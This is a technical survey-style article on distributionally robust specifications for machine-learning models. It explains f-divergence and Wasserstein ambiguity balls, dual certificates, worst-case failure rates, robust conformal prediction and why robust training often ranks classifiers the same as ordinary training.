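# Distributionally robust specifications over Wasserstein and divergence balls

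## What the specification says and the two ways of measuring distance

A distributionally robust specification requires a machine-learning model's average loss, or the share of inputs on which it fails, to stay below a limit for every probability distribution within a stated distance of a reference distribution. The reference is usually the distribution that produced the training or test data. Most work uses one of two families of distance. An f-divergence measures how unevenly one distribution reweights another, and a Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

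Suppose an image classifier fails on 1% of its inputs under test conditions. The distribution of inputs and their correct labels under those conditions is called the nominal distribution, P. If the operator then fits a new camera, or winter comes, the images change and the failure rate may no longer be 1%. Any guarantee about the new failure rate depends on how we describe the change.

### Three specifications

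The strictest promise leaves probability out. It fixes a region S of inputs and demands:

> for every x in S, the output f(x) has the required property.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes such a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. In the usual case, local robustness, S is a norm ball around a single correctly classified image. It contains all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most some small ε, and the classifier must give all of them the same label. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that testing cannot establish this, because a test checks one input vector and the claim covers the whole set. The classifier with the 1% failure rate may well satisfy the claim around many individual images, but it cannot be correct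 throughout any region that contains one of its failures.

A claim about one distribution tolerates failures and counts them:

> for X drawn from P, the probability that f(X) has the required property is at least η.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) gives a method for deciding such claims for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for computing a guaranteed range for the probability itself. The example classifier satisfies the claim with η = 0.99, but this guarantee does not extend to any other distribution, however similar to P.

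The distributionally robust form puts a quantifier over distributions in front of the average:

> for every distribution Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, the average loss under Q is at most τ.

Here D is the distance and ρ the radius. The set of all such Q is a ball around P, and any set of distributions over which a specification must hold is called an ambiguity set. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) states its guarantees in this form. With τ at 5%, the guarantee would be that the classifier fails on at most one input in twenty, on average, under any distribution within ρ of P. It does not identify those inputs. At ρ = 0 the guarantee covers P alone, and for certain balls it is close to a guarantee about every input.

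### Certifying a model and training one

Write z for an input together with its label, and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the failure rate. Let R(Q) be the average loss when z comes from Q. The worst-case risk is then

> sup { R(Q) : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ },

the least number that R(Q) never exceeds anywhere in the ball. The specification holds exactly when this number is at most τ.

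Nobody can try every distribution in the ball, so in practice one computes a certificate, which is a number proven to be at least as large as the worst-case risk. A certificate below τ proves that the model meets the specification, but one above τ leaves the question open because the bound may be loose. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for claims about every input, where a scalable verifier may fail to confirm a property that is true. It also warns against concluding that a model is robust because an attack on it has failed. A similar mistake is easy to make with distributions. The risk on a winter data set inside the ball is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and testing on more such data sets cannot give an upper bound.

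Certification bounds the worst-case risk of a finished model, while robust training searches for parameters that make that risk small. Robust training without a certificate may produce a better model, but it does not show that the model meets the specification. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) do both in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Their training procedure alters each example to increase the loss minus a penalty for the distance moved, then updates the network on the altered example. A separate theorem bounds the trained network's worst-case loss. The training guarantees require a smooth loss and a large enough penalty, which limits them to modest robustness, and they call their method a heuristic for large perturbations. Weber and colleagues only certify. Their method needs only a model's losses on a sample, so the model can be a black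 box, and they apply it to classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Historically, the search for a good decision came first. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey published in *Acta Numerica* in 2025, traces the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock before seeing demand, knowing only its mean and variance. Scarf looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Operations researchers later developed robust optimisation, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst parameter value in a set. Control engineers worked independently on systems that keep performing when their parameters vary. Distributionally robust optimisation also guards against the worst case, but over a set of distributions rather than a set of parameter values.

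Fixing a mean and a variance is a crude way to express what one knows, because very different distributions share both, including some that ample data would rule out. Pflug and Wozabal in 2007, using a transport distance, and Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, using f-divergences, worked instead with the set of distributions near a reference distribution. The radius of this set can shrink as data accumulate.

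### f-divergences: the price of reweighting

Suppose there are only two kinds of image. Under P, 99% are clear and 1% are blurred, and the classifier fails on exactly the blurred ones. Under a new distribution Q, 5% are blurred. The likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability under Q divided by its probability under P, is 5 for a blurred image and 0.95/0.99, about 0.96, for a clear one.

An f-divergence averages a penalty on this ratio:

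> D(Q, P) = the average of f(t) under P, where t is the likelihood ratio.

The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when no weight changes. This formula applies when Q puts no weight on inputs that P never produces. The table lists four choices of f and the divergence each gives for the shift above and for a shift of the same four percentage points in a common kind of image.

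| Divergence | f(t) | Share rises from 1% to 5% | Share rises from 50% to 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | 0.0413 | 0.0032 |
| Chi-square | ½(t − 1)² | 0.0808 | 0.0032 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | 0.0078 | 0.0008 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, so it is the same in both columns. The other three are larger when the event that becomes more likely is rare. Chi-square is about 25 times as large in the rare case as in the common one. This matters for safety claims because failures are usually rare. A chi-square ball large enough to allow a four-point increase in a common group may be far too small to allow the same increase in a rare failure.

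Papers use different conventions, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which ones apply. The factor of one half in chi-square follows a 2017 paper by Namkoong and Duchi, and *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) adopts the same definition. Kuhn and colleagues leave the factor out, so the first shift has size 0.162 by their definition. Weber and colleagues take the square root of the Hellinger entry, which turns 0.0078 into 0.089. The order of the arguments also matters. Reversing them gives the KL divergence of P from Q, which is 0.025 for the same pair.

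### Wasserstein distances: the price of moving

The numbers in the table would be the same whether a blurred image looked nearly identical to a clear one or nothing like it. A Wasserstein distance takes this similarity into account through a cost for moving one unit of probability from one input to another. The cost is usually a power of some metric d.

The second ingredient is a coupling, a joint distribution over pairs of inputs whose first member follows P and whose second follows Q. It amounts to a transport plan. Put the clear and the blurred images at distance 2 from each other. One plan moves 4% of the mass from clear to blurred and leaves the rest in place, at an average distance of 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. Another moves 5% from clear to blurred and 1% back, for an average of 0.12. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, here 0.08. In general, for order p,

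> W_p(Q, P) = the least value, over all couplings, of (the average of dᵖ)^(1/p).

At order 1 this is the average distance moved. At order 2 the example gives √(0.04 × 2²) = 0.4. At order infinity only the longest move counts, so the distance is 2, and it would still be 2 if only one image in a million became blurred. For any pair of distributions, the distance never falls as the order rises, so the order-1 ball is the largest for a given radius.

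What a certificate covers depends on the order of the distance. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, stress that a bound of order 1 limits the average change but sets no fixed limit on the change to any one input. With a radius of 0.08, 4% of the images may move by 2 units, or one in a thousand may move by 80. A bound of order infinity with the same radius limits every image to a move of at most 0.08 units.

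The cost function is a modelling decision. Sinha and colleagues assign infinite cost to changing a label, so only the images can move. They also use the squared distance without taking a root, which turns the 0.4 above into a radius of 0.16. Kumar and colleagues certify against colour shifts, which can be large in pixel distance even when they would hardly trouble a person, so they measure a shift by the parameters of the colour change.

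### Inputs that the nominal distribution never produces

Suppose now that the new camera brightens every image by 0.1 in the chosen metric, and that no new image is identical to an old one. The KL and chi-square divergences are then infinite, and total variation and the Hellinger distance both equal 1, their maximum. The Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1 at every order.

The behaviour of f for large t explains the first two results. Each unit of mass that Q puts on inputs P never produces adds the limit of f(t)/t, as t grows, to the divergence. For KL and chi-square this limit is infinite, so a ball of finite radius contains only distributions that reweight what P can already produce. For total variation and squared Hellinger the limit is one half, so Q can put some mass on new inputs. This mass can be up to ρ in a total variation ball of radius ρ, and up to 2r − r² in a squared Hellinger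 ball of radius r, which is almost 2% at r = 0.01. Reversing the arguments of KL also allows new inputs.

Many authors require that Q put no mass where P has none. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a restricted ambiguity set and note that most work on total variation uses it. Without this restriction, Q can put mass where P has none, and good performance under P does not limit the loss there. A bound then requires a known maximum loss, which Weber and colleagues assume.

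Total variation is also a transport distance in which every move counts as length 1, however short. This is why a total variation ball can include distributions that produce new inputs, yet a slight brightening of every image gives the largest possible distance. In a Wasserstein distance built on a metric, longer moves count for more. At order 1, moving a share m of the inputs by a distance d gives a Wasserstein distance of at most m × d, whether or not P ever produces the destination.

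Kumar and colleagues conclude that divergences are unsuitable for out-of-distribution shifts, which they define as having non-overlapping support. This conclusion applies to the new camera, but not to a winter that only brings more blurred images. In that case the KL divergence is a modest 0.0413, and the Wasserstein distance may be the awkward choice. If blurred images lay at distance 50 from clear ones, the same four-point rise would need a radius of 2 at order 1, and a ball that wide also contains distributions in which every image has moved by 2 units. Which distance suits a specification depends on whether one expects familiar inputs in new proportions or new inputs.

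The choice of distance also matters when the ball is centred on the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each of n observed samples. A KL or chi-square ball around it contains only reweightings of those samples. Weber and colleagues observe that any continuous distribution lies at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from an empirical one, so a Hellinger ball of radius less than 1 excludes the distribution that generated the samples if that distribution is continuous. A Wasserstein ball can include it, which is part of what Sinha and colleagues mean when they say such balls provide a kind of robustness to unseen data. Weber and colleagues avoid the problem by centring their ball on P itself and using the samples only to estimate the mean and variance of the loss.

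## The worst case over a divergence ball

Because every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball only reweights what P already produces, one can compute the worst-case risk from averages under P. Write L(z) for the likelihood ratio of Q to P at z, and E for an average under P. The average loss under Q is then E[Lℓ], because drawing from Q has the same effect on an average as drawing from P and weighting each draw by L. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the search in these terms:

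> maximise E[Lℓ] over all functions L ≥ 0 with E[L] = 1 and E[f(L)] ≤ ρ.

The condition E[L] = 1 ensures that reweighting by L gives a probability distribution, and the condition on f keeps that distribution inside the ball. The objective is linear in L and the constraints are convex, so every local maximum is a global maximum. However, the problem has one unknown for every possible input.

### Two multipliers in place of a function

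The dual problem replaces all those unknowns with two numbers. Take any λ ≥ 0 and any b. For every L that satisfies the constraints,

> E[Lℓ] ≤ E[Lℓ] + λ(ρ − E[f(L)]) + b(1 − E[L]),

because the first added term is at least zero and the second is exactly zero. Collecting the terms that contain L turns the right-hand side into

> λρ + b + E[L(ℓ − b) − λf(L)].

Now drop the constraints, apart from L ≥ 0, and let L take whatever value makes this expression largest. Nothing links one input to another any more, so the maximisation can be done separately at each input. Define f*(s) as the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0, a function known as the convex conjugate of f. For λ > 0, the best choice at an input with loss ℓ contributes λf*((ℓ − b)/λ), and so

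> worst-case risk ≤ λρ + b + E[λf*((ℓ − b)/λ)].

Every pair (λ, b) gives a certificate, and the tightest certificate has the smallest right-hand side. Kuhn and colleagues prove that this smallest value equals the worst-case risk if ρ is positive, f is continuous at 1 and the average loss under P is not minus infinity. They credit the result to Ben-Tal and colleagues for discrete nominal distributions and to Shapiro for general ones.

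For any fixed L, the expression with the two added terms is linear in λ and b. The dual objective is the maximum of these linear functions over all L, so it is convex and a standard solver can find its minimum. The model's size does not affect the difficulty of the minimisation, because the model enters only through its losses. After running the model once on each of n samples, one needs only the n losses to minimise over λ and b. Training is harder, because the dual is jointly convex in λ, b and the model's parameters only if the loss is convex in the parameters, which it is not for most neural networks.

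In the dual for total variation and squared Hellinger balls that admit new inputs, Kuhn and colleagues require b + λ/2 to be at least the known maximum loss over all possible inputs.

### Exponential and linear reweighting

For the KL divergence, f*(s) = eˢ − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], and substituting this leaves a problem in one number:

> worst-case risk = inf over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)].

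*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, a paper on investment portfolios, uses the same formula, which finance knows as the entropic value-at-risk; *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) likewise credits it to Ben-Tal and colleagues. The worst-case likelihood ratio is

> L = exp(ℓ/λ) / E[exp(ℓ/λ)].

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. Each extra unit of loss multiplies an input's weight by exp(1/λ), so a smaller λ means a stronger tilt. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) shows that when the equation for the tilt has a solution, a worst-case distribution exists and has this form. On a finite sample, once the radius is large enough to put all the weight on the largest loss, the equation has no solution and the worst-case risk equals the largest loss.

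For chi-square with the factor of one half, the best ratio is L = 1 + (ℓ − b)/λ wherever this is positive, and zero elsewhere. The weight now rises linearly with the loss, and inputs with losses below a cutoff a = b − λ drop out altogether. Duchi and Namkoong minimise over λ by hand, which leaves

> worst-case risk = inf over a of a + √(1 + 2ρ) · √(E[(ℓ − a)₊²]),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Only losses above the cutoff count, and the square gives the largest of them the most influence. The authors conclude that guarding against shifts in such a ball amounts to controlling the upper tail of the loss under P.

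### An example with five losses

Suppose five test cases have losses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and equal weight. The mean and variance are both 2. At radius 0.16 the worst-case weights are as follows.

| Loss | Nominal weight | Worst case, half chi-square | Worst case, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
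| Average loss | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.79 |

The chi-square column comes from λ = 2.5 and b = 2, which give likelihood ratios of 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8. Their squared distances from 1 average 0.32, and half of that is 0.16, so this distribution lies on the boundary of the ball. Its average loss is 2.80, so the worst case is at least 2.80. The dual objective is the sum of λρ = 0.4, b = 2 and the average of λf*, which is 0.4. This sum is an upper bound on the worst case and also equals 2.80, so the worst case is 2.80.

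The KL column uses λ ≈ 2.37. A suboptimal λ loosens the bound but keeps the certificate valid. With λ = 5, for example, the KL formula gives an upper bound of 3.00 instead of 2.79.

### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The chi-square answer in the example equals 2 + √(2 × 0.16 × 2), the mean plus the square root of 2ρ times the variance. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give a short proof. Because L averages 1, the increase in risk is E[(L − 1)(ℓ − mean)]. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this by the square root of E[(L − 1)²] times the standard deviation of the loss, and inside the ball E[(L − 1)²] is at most 2ρ. Hence, for half chi-square,

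> worst-case risk ≤ mean + √(2ρ · variance).

This bound holds at every radius. It is exact when L − 1 can be proportional to ℓ − mean without any weight becoming negative, and that requires

> √(2ρ) · (mean − smallest loss) ≤ standard deviation.

In the example, the condition holds up to ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 3.41, while the true worst case is 3.37, attained by a distribution that puts no weight on the two smallest losses. At ρ = 2, all the weight can go on the largest loss, so the worst case is 4, but the formula gives 4.83. The 2016 paper also shows that, for losses with range M, the formula exceeds the worst-case risk by at most 2Mρ.

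*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) extends the expansion to every f-divergence whose f is smooth near 1, with a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows. Under any normalisation of f, the term added to the mean is then approximately √(2ρ · variance / f″(1)). KL and half chi-square both have f″(1) = 1, which is why the last two columns of the table nearly agree. Chi-square without the half has f″(1) = 2, and squared Hellinger as defined earlier has f″(1) = ¼. The expansion does not apply to total variation, because its f has a kink at 1.

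At small radii, changing from one smooth divergence to another does little more than rescale the radius. The choice matters much more at larger radii and for rare events. For example, if an event has probability one in a million under P and the radius is 0.5, its probability can reach 0.1% in the half chi-square ball and about 5% in the KL ball.

### Infinite values and missing failures

The KL formula needs E[exp(ℓ/λ)] to be finite for at least one λ. For a lognormal or Pareto loss, this expectation is infinite for every λ, and so is the worst-case risk at every positive radius. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, attribute this to distributions that have an infinite mean but a finite KL divergence from the nominal distribution P. Mixing a small share of one of these into P gives a distribution whose mean is still infinite. The mixture's divergence from P shrinks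 at least in proportion to the share, so every ball of positive radius contains such a mixture.

A chi-square ball gives a finite value whenever the loss has a finite second moment. Kruse and colleagues object that it can be too restrictive. Around a lognormal distribution, balls defined by polynomial divergences such as chi-square include lognormals with a slightly larger variance parameter but no power laws, although limited data rarely rule power laws out. For these cases, they construct a family of divergences between KL and the polynomial ones. The worst-case failure rate is always finite because the loss never exceeds 1, but the worst case for squared error or log loss may be infinite. A calculation on a finite sample will not reveal an infinite KL worst case, since the value it gives never exceeds the largest observed loss.

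A sample with no failures is a more serious obstacle for safety claims. Suppose a model fails on one in a thousand inputs and a test set of 1,000 contains no failures, which happens with a probability of about 37%. Every reweighting of the sample therefore has zero average loss, and the worst-case risk over the KL or chi-square ball around the sample is zero at any radius. But a half chi-square ball of radius 0.05 around the true distribution P contains distributions with a failure rate of 1.1%.

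Reversing the arguments of KL does not solve this. Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) show in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* that, in the reversed ball, any unseen input can have a probability of up to 1 − exp(−ρ), however little it resembles the sample. At radius 0.05, this is 4.9%. A larger radius does not help either if P is continuous, because the obstacle already noted for Hellinger balls applies to every f-divergence. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a ball around a sample contains such a P only if it contains every distribution.

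### Estimating the worst case from a sample

The ball around a sample can still serve as an estimate of the ball around P. Duchi and Namkoong study how good that estimate is when the radius stays fixed as n grows, which is the relevant case for a shift that more data will not remove. They use the Cressie-Read family of divergences, in which f(t) grows like tᵏ. Chi-square has k = 2, and KL is the limit as k falls to 1. With k* = k/(k − 1), they prove for bounded losses that the error shrinks like

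> n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this power of n for all distributions. For k of 2 or more this is the familiar 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. At k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3) and halving the error takes eight times as much.

Rare events explain the slower rates. An event of probability 1/n is absent from a sample of size n about 37% of the time. A distribution in a ball with power k can give that event probability of roughly n^(−1/k*), so the sample may miss a contribution of that size to the worst case. For KL, this contribution shrinks only as 1/log n. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the required sample size for KL, chi-square and the wider Cressie-Read family.

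The worst-case rates may not describe a particular problem. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, under smoothness and moment conditions, the fitted parameters have a normal limit and converge at the usual 1/√n rate. But the explicit constants in their finite-sample theorem are large. For losses between 0 and 1, k = 2, ρ = 0.5 and a million samples, the theorem bounds the error by about 0.41 at 90% confidence, which is far too loose to certify a failure rate of a few per cent.

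Their experiments test whether minimising the estimated worst case produces better models. In one, they replaced up to 10% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with typewritten ones, then trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network, without labels marking which digits were typewritten. They used the chi-square divergence with a radius of 50, large enough to put all the weight on any 1% of the sample. With 10% typewritten digits in training, the error on typewritten test digits fell from 2.1% under ordinary training to 0.61%. With ten typewritten images per digit, the error on typewritten nines fell from 19% to 10.8%. Errors on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points.

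The gain nearly disappeared when the training set had no typewritten digits. The overall error fell only from 17.4% to 16.8%, and the error on sixes rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. This is expected, because the ball then contains only reweightings of handwritten digits.

A second experiment, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17% and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. A method that trades average performance for tail performance should not improve the average. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that part of the gain came from ordinary regularisation, which reduces overfitting.

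## Pass-or-fail properties under a divergence ball

Many safety specifications concern a property that each output either has or lacks. The loss is then 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and there is no need to solve the dual problem. The worst-case failure rate depends only on the nominal failure rate p, the divergence and the radius ρ, regardless of the model's size or the kinds of input it fails on.

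### Reduction to two coin flips

Suppose p lies strictly between 0 and 1, and let Q be a distribution with failure rate q. The likelihood ratio L then averages q/p over the failing inputs and (1 − q)/(1 − p) over the passing ones. Because f is convex, the average of f(L) over a group of inputs is at least f of the average of L. Applying this to both groups gives

> D(Q, P) ≥ p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

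We write d(q, p) for the right-hand side, which is the divergence between two pass-or-fail distributions with failure probabilities q and p. The inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, by which no processing of the data can increase an f-divergence. Here the processing replaces each input with its verdict.

Every Q in the ball therefore has d(q, p) ≤ ρ. Conversely, take any q that satisfies this condition, multiply the weight of every failing input by q/p and multiply the weight of every passing input by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The result is a distribution with failure rate q at a distance of exactly d(q, p) from P. Hence

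> worst-case failure rate = the largest q with d(q, p) ≤ ρ.

The argument also covers distributions that produce new inputs. Including them in a total variation or Hellinger ball can raise the worst-case failure rate only when p = 0, because any failure must then come from a new input.

For half chi-square, d(q, p) = (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so

> worst-case failure rate = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

or 1 if the formula exceeds 1. This is the earlier mean-plus-standard-deviation formula, since a 0-1 loss has variance p(1 − p). For a pass-or-fail property it is exact until it reaches 1.

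With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case failure rate is about 5.4%. The worst-case rate under KL divergence has no such closed form, but a bisection search gives about 8%. At the same radius, total variation gives 11% and squared Hellinger 27%. The Hellinger figure is high partly because of how that divergence is scaled. At radius 0.025, which for very small shifts matches KL and half chi-square at radius 0.1, it gives 10%.

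### The nominal rate that a robust limit demands

For fixed q, d(q, p) falls as p rises towards q. A failure rate that is possible in the ball around one model's p is therefore also possible when p is higher, so the worst case never improves as the nominal rate gets worse. It follows that a limit τ on the failure rate throughout the ball is equivalent to a stricter limit p* on the nominal rate. For half chi-square, solving the formula for p gives

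> p* = τ² / (τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρτ(1 − τ))).

The table gives p* at radius 0.1.

| Limit throughout the ball | Nominal limit, half chi-square | Nominal limit, KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 0.046% | 1 in 6 million |
| 0.1% | 5 in a million | about 10⁻⁴⁷ |

When τ is much smaller than ρ, the half chi-square limit is close to τ²/(2ρ), so making the robust limit τ ten times stricter requires a nominal rate about a hundred times lower. The KL limit shrinks exponentially in ρ/τ, and the last entry in its column is too small for any amount of testing to confirm.

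Operations researchers face the same problem with chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, impose such a constraint on every distribution in an f-divergence ball, and *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* covers the KL case. The stricter threshold is usually called the perturbed risk level.

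Because of this equivalence, ordinary testing can check the robust specification. Showing with 95% confidence that a nominal failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent tests without a failure. Showing that the rate stays below 1% throughout the half chi-square ball of radius 0.1 takes about 6,600 such tests, and for the KL ball of the same radius it takes about 18 million.

It also handles the failure-free sample, which the ball around the empirical distribution could not handle. After 1,000 tests without a failure, p is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. With p set to 0.3%, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 2.0% in the half chi-square ball of radius 0.05 around P.

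### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies the reduction to models that return a set of possible labels instead of one. The set fails when it omits the true label, and its coverage is the probability that it includes that label.

The standard construction, split conformal prediction, uses a score that is high when a label fits an input badly. It computes the scores of the true labels on held-out validation data and takes roughly their 95% quantile as a threshold. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the validation data, this set contains the true label with probability at least 95%. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets are larger.

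Under a shift, the threshold must be at least the 95% quantile of the scores under every distribution in the ball. For any fixed threshold, omitting the true label is a pass-or-fail event, so the coin-flip formula applies. Cauchois and colleagues conclude that the worst-case quantile equals an ordinary quantile of the nominal scores at a higher level, which depends only on f, ρ and the desired coverage. For 95% coverage in the half chi-square ball of radius 0.1, the table gives a nominal failure rate of 0.86%, so the threshold rises from the 95% to the 99.14% quantile of the nominal scores.

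Their closed form for chi-square contains a slip. They state the expression with √(2ρβ(1 − β)), where β is the nominal coverage, for f(t) = (t − 1)², but it is correct for f(t) = ½(t − 1)². For (t − 1)², the root should be √(ρβ(1 − β)), which lowers the worst case from 5.4% to 4.1% for p = 1% and ρ = 0.1. Using the printed formula with (t − 1)² makes the sets larger than necessary, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

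Their coverage theorem accounts for the finite validation sample. It assumes independent examples, a model fitted on separate data, and a divergence such as KL or chi-square for which f(t)/t grows without limit. If the new distribution lies within ρ of the nominal one, coverage falls short of the target by at most c/(n + 1), where n is the number of validation examples and c depends on f, ρ and the target. In the example c is about 3.3, so with 1,000 examples the shortfall is at most about a third of a percentage point. Using a slightly higher quantile removes the shortfall. The theorem averages coverage over both the validation sample and the new example, and gives no guarantee for a particular input.

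If the shift is larger than ρ, the guarantee weakens gradually. For sets built for radius 0.1, a shift of size 0.2 can raise the failure rate from 5% to about 6.7% when the validation sample is large.

The theorem requires a bound only on the divergence between the old and new distributions of scores, which is never larger than the divergence between the old and new distributions of inputs and labels. A new camera makes the KL divergence between the input-label distributions infinite, but it may barely change the scores. Checking how much the scores change requires labelled images from the new camera.

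An experiment on nine regression data sets suggests the gap can be wide. Cauchois and colleagues reweighted the test inputs along their main direction of variation and built prediction intervals for a chi-square radius of 0.01. On five of the data sets, average coverage stayed above the 95% target even though the measured divergences there ranged from 0.02 to 3.65. This is probably because the shifts, unlike the worst case, did not concentrate extra weight on the inputs where the intervals failed.

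They also tested image classifiers on newly collected versions of standard test sets. On the new images, ordinary conformal sets covered 88% instead of 95% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 80% instead of 90% for ImageNet. If coverage on the original data was at its target, the coin-flip inequality implies that both new distributions lie at a half chi-square distance of at least 0.05 from the original ones. Robust sets, with radii estimated from the validation data, covered more in each case.

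### Robust and ordinary risk rank classifiers alike

Because the worst-case failure rate rises with p, the classifier with the lowest nominal failure rate also has the lowest worst-case rate. This undermines a common reason for training against a divergence ball. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove the result for the failure rate, or 0-1 risk, as Theorem 1 of *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* If a classifier's worst-case failure rate is below 1, another classifier has a higher worst-case rate exactly when it has a higher nominal rate. If the worst-case rate is 1, it is also 1 for every classifier with a higher nominal rate. The same holds on a finite sample, so choosing a model's settings by worst-case failure rate selects those with the lowest ordinary failure rate on that sample.

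A similar result applies beyond divergence balls. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) considers conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, the average loss over the worst α share of cases. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, the CVaR of its 0-1 loss is the error rate divided by α, or 1 if that is smaller. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to quantiles, exponentially tilted averages and a wider class of criteria. These results hold because the distribution of a 0-1 loss depends only on p, the probability that the loss is 1, so minimizing p also minimizes any criterion that never falls as p rises.

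Practitioners usually train classifiers on a smoother surrogate for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, because the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and its gradient can't guide an optimiser. These surrogates are classification-calibrated. This means that with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising their average gives the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input under P.

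Hu and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that robust training with common calibrated losses has the same target. Suppose the robust solution predicted label a at some inputs where label m is more probable under P. Calibration implies that a has more weight than m there in the worst-case distribution, so its weight relative to m must be higher than under P. But moving a little weight back from a to m would increase the loss, since the model does worse on m, and would also bring the distribution closer to P, so this distribution could not have been the worst case. The theorem assumes that P is known and that the model can represent any measurable function. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions.

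Theorem 3 covers finite data and restricted models, including neural networks, when the output is a single number. Under the theorem, every stationary point of robust training (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. In the KL case, this is because the worst-case distribution multiplies each example's gradient by a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). Ordinary training on the loss λ exp(ℓ/λ), with λ fixed at its value at the stationary point, has the same gradient there up to a constant factor. If λ is 1 and ℓ is the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is positive for a correct prediction, the new loss is 1 + e⁻ᵐ, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. The exponential loss is also a calibrated surrogate, but it is more sensitive to outliers than the logistic loss.

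Despite Theorem 3, robust training can change the outcome, because two calibrated losses can produce different classifiers when the model is too simple to represent the Bayes classifier. This happened in Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with typewritten digits. But given the theorem, we can no longer expect the change to generally make the error rate more robust.

Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight data sets with a KL radius of 0.5, and robust training gave a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error rose from 10.0% to 11.5%. By the coin-flip formula, that raises the worst-case error rate from about 50% to about 52%. Robust training did achieve the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, so the optimisation had worked, but the lower surrogate loss did not bring a lower error rate.

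### What the ranking result leaves standing

Theorem 1 concerns the choice between classifiers, whereas certification checks whether a given classifier meets a fixed limit. If the limit is 5%, a classifier with a 1% nominal failure rate satisfies the ordinary specification but violates the robust one at half chi-square radius 0.1, even if it is the best classifier available. The certified number depends entirely on p and ρ, so it is only as useful as the reasons for believing that future distributions lie within ρ.

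The ranking result also fails when losses are graded rather than pass-or-fail. The earlier example with five losses had a mean of 2 and a worst case of 2.80 under the half chi-square divergence. A model with a loss of 2.1 on every case has a higher mean but a lower worst case, since both are 2.1. Hu and colleagues accept that robust training can help in regression, where the training loss is often also the loss that matters, but warn that outliers may dominate it.

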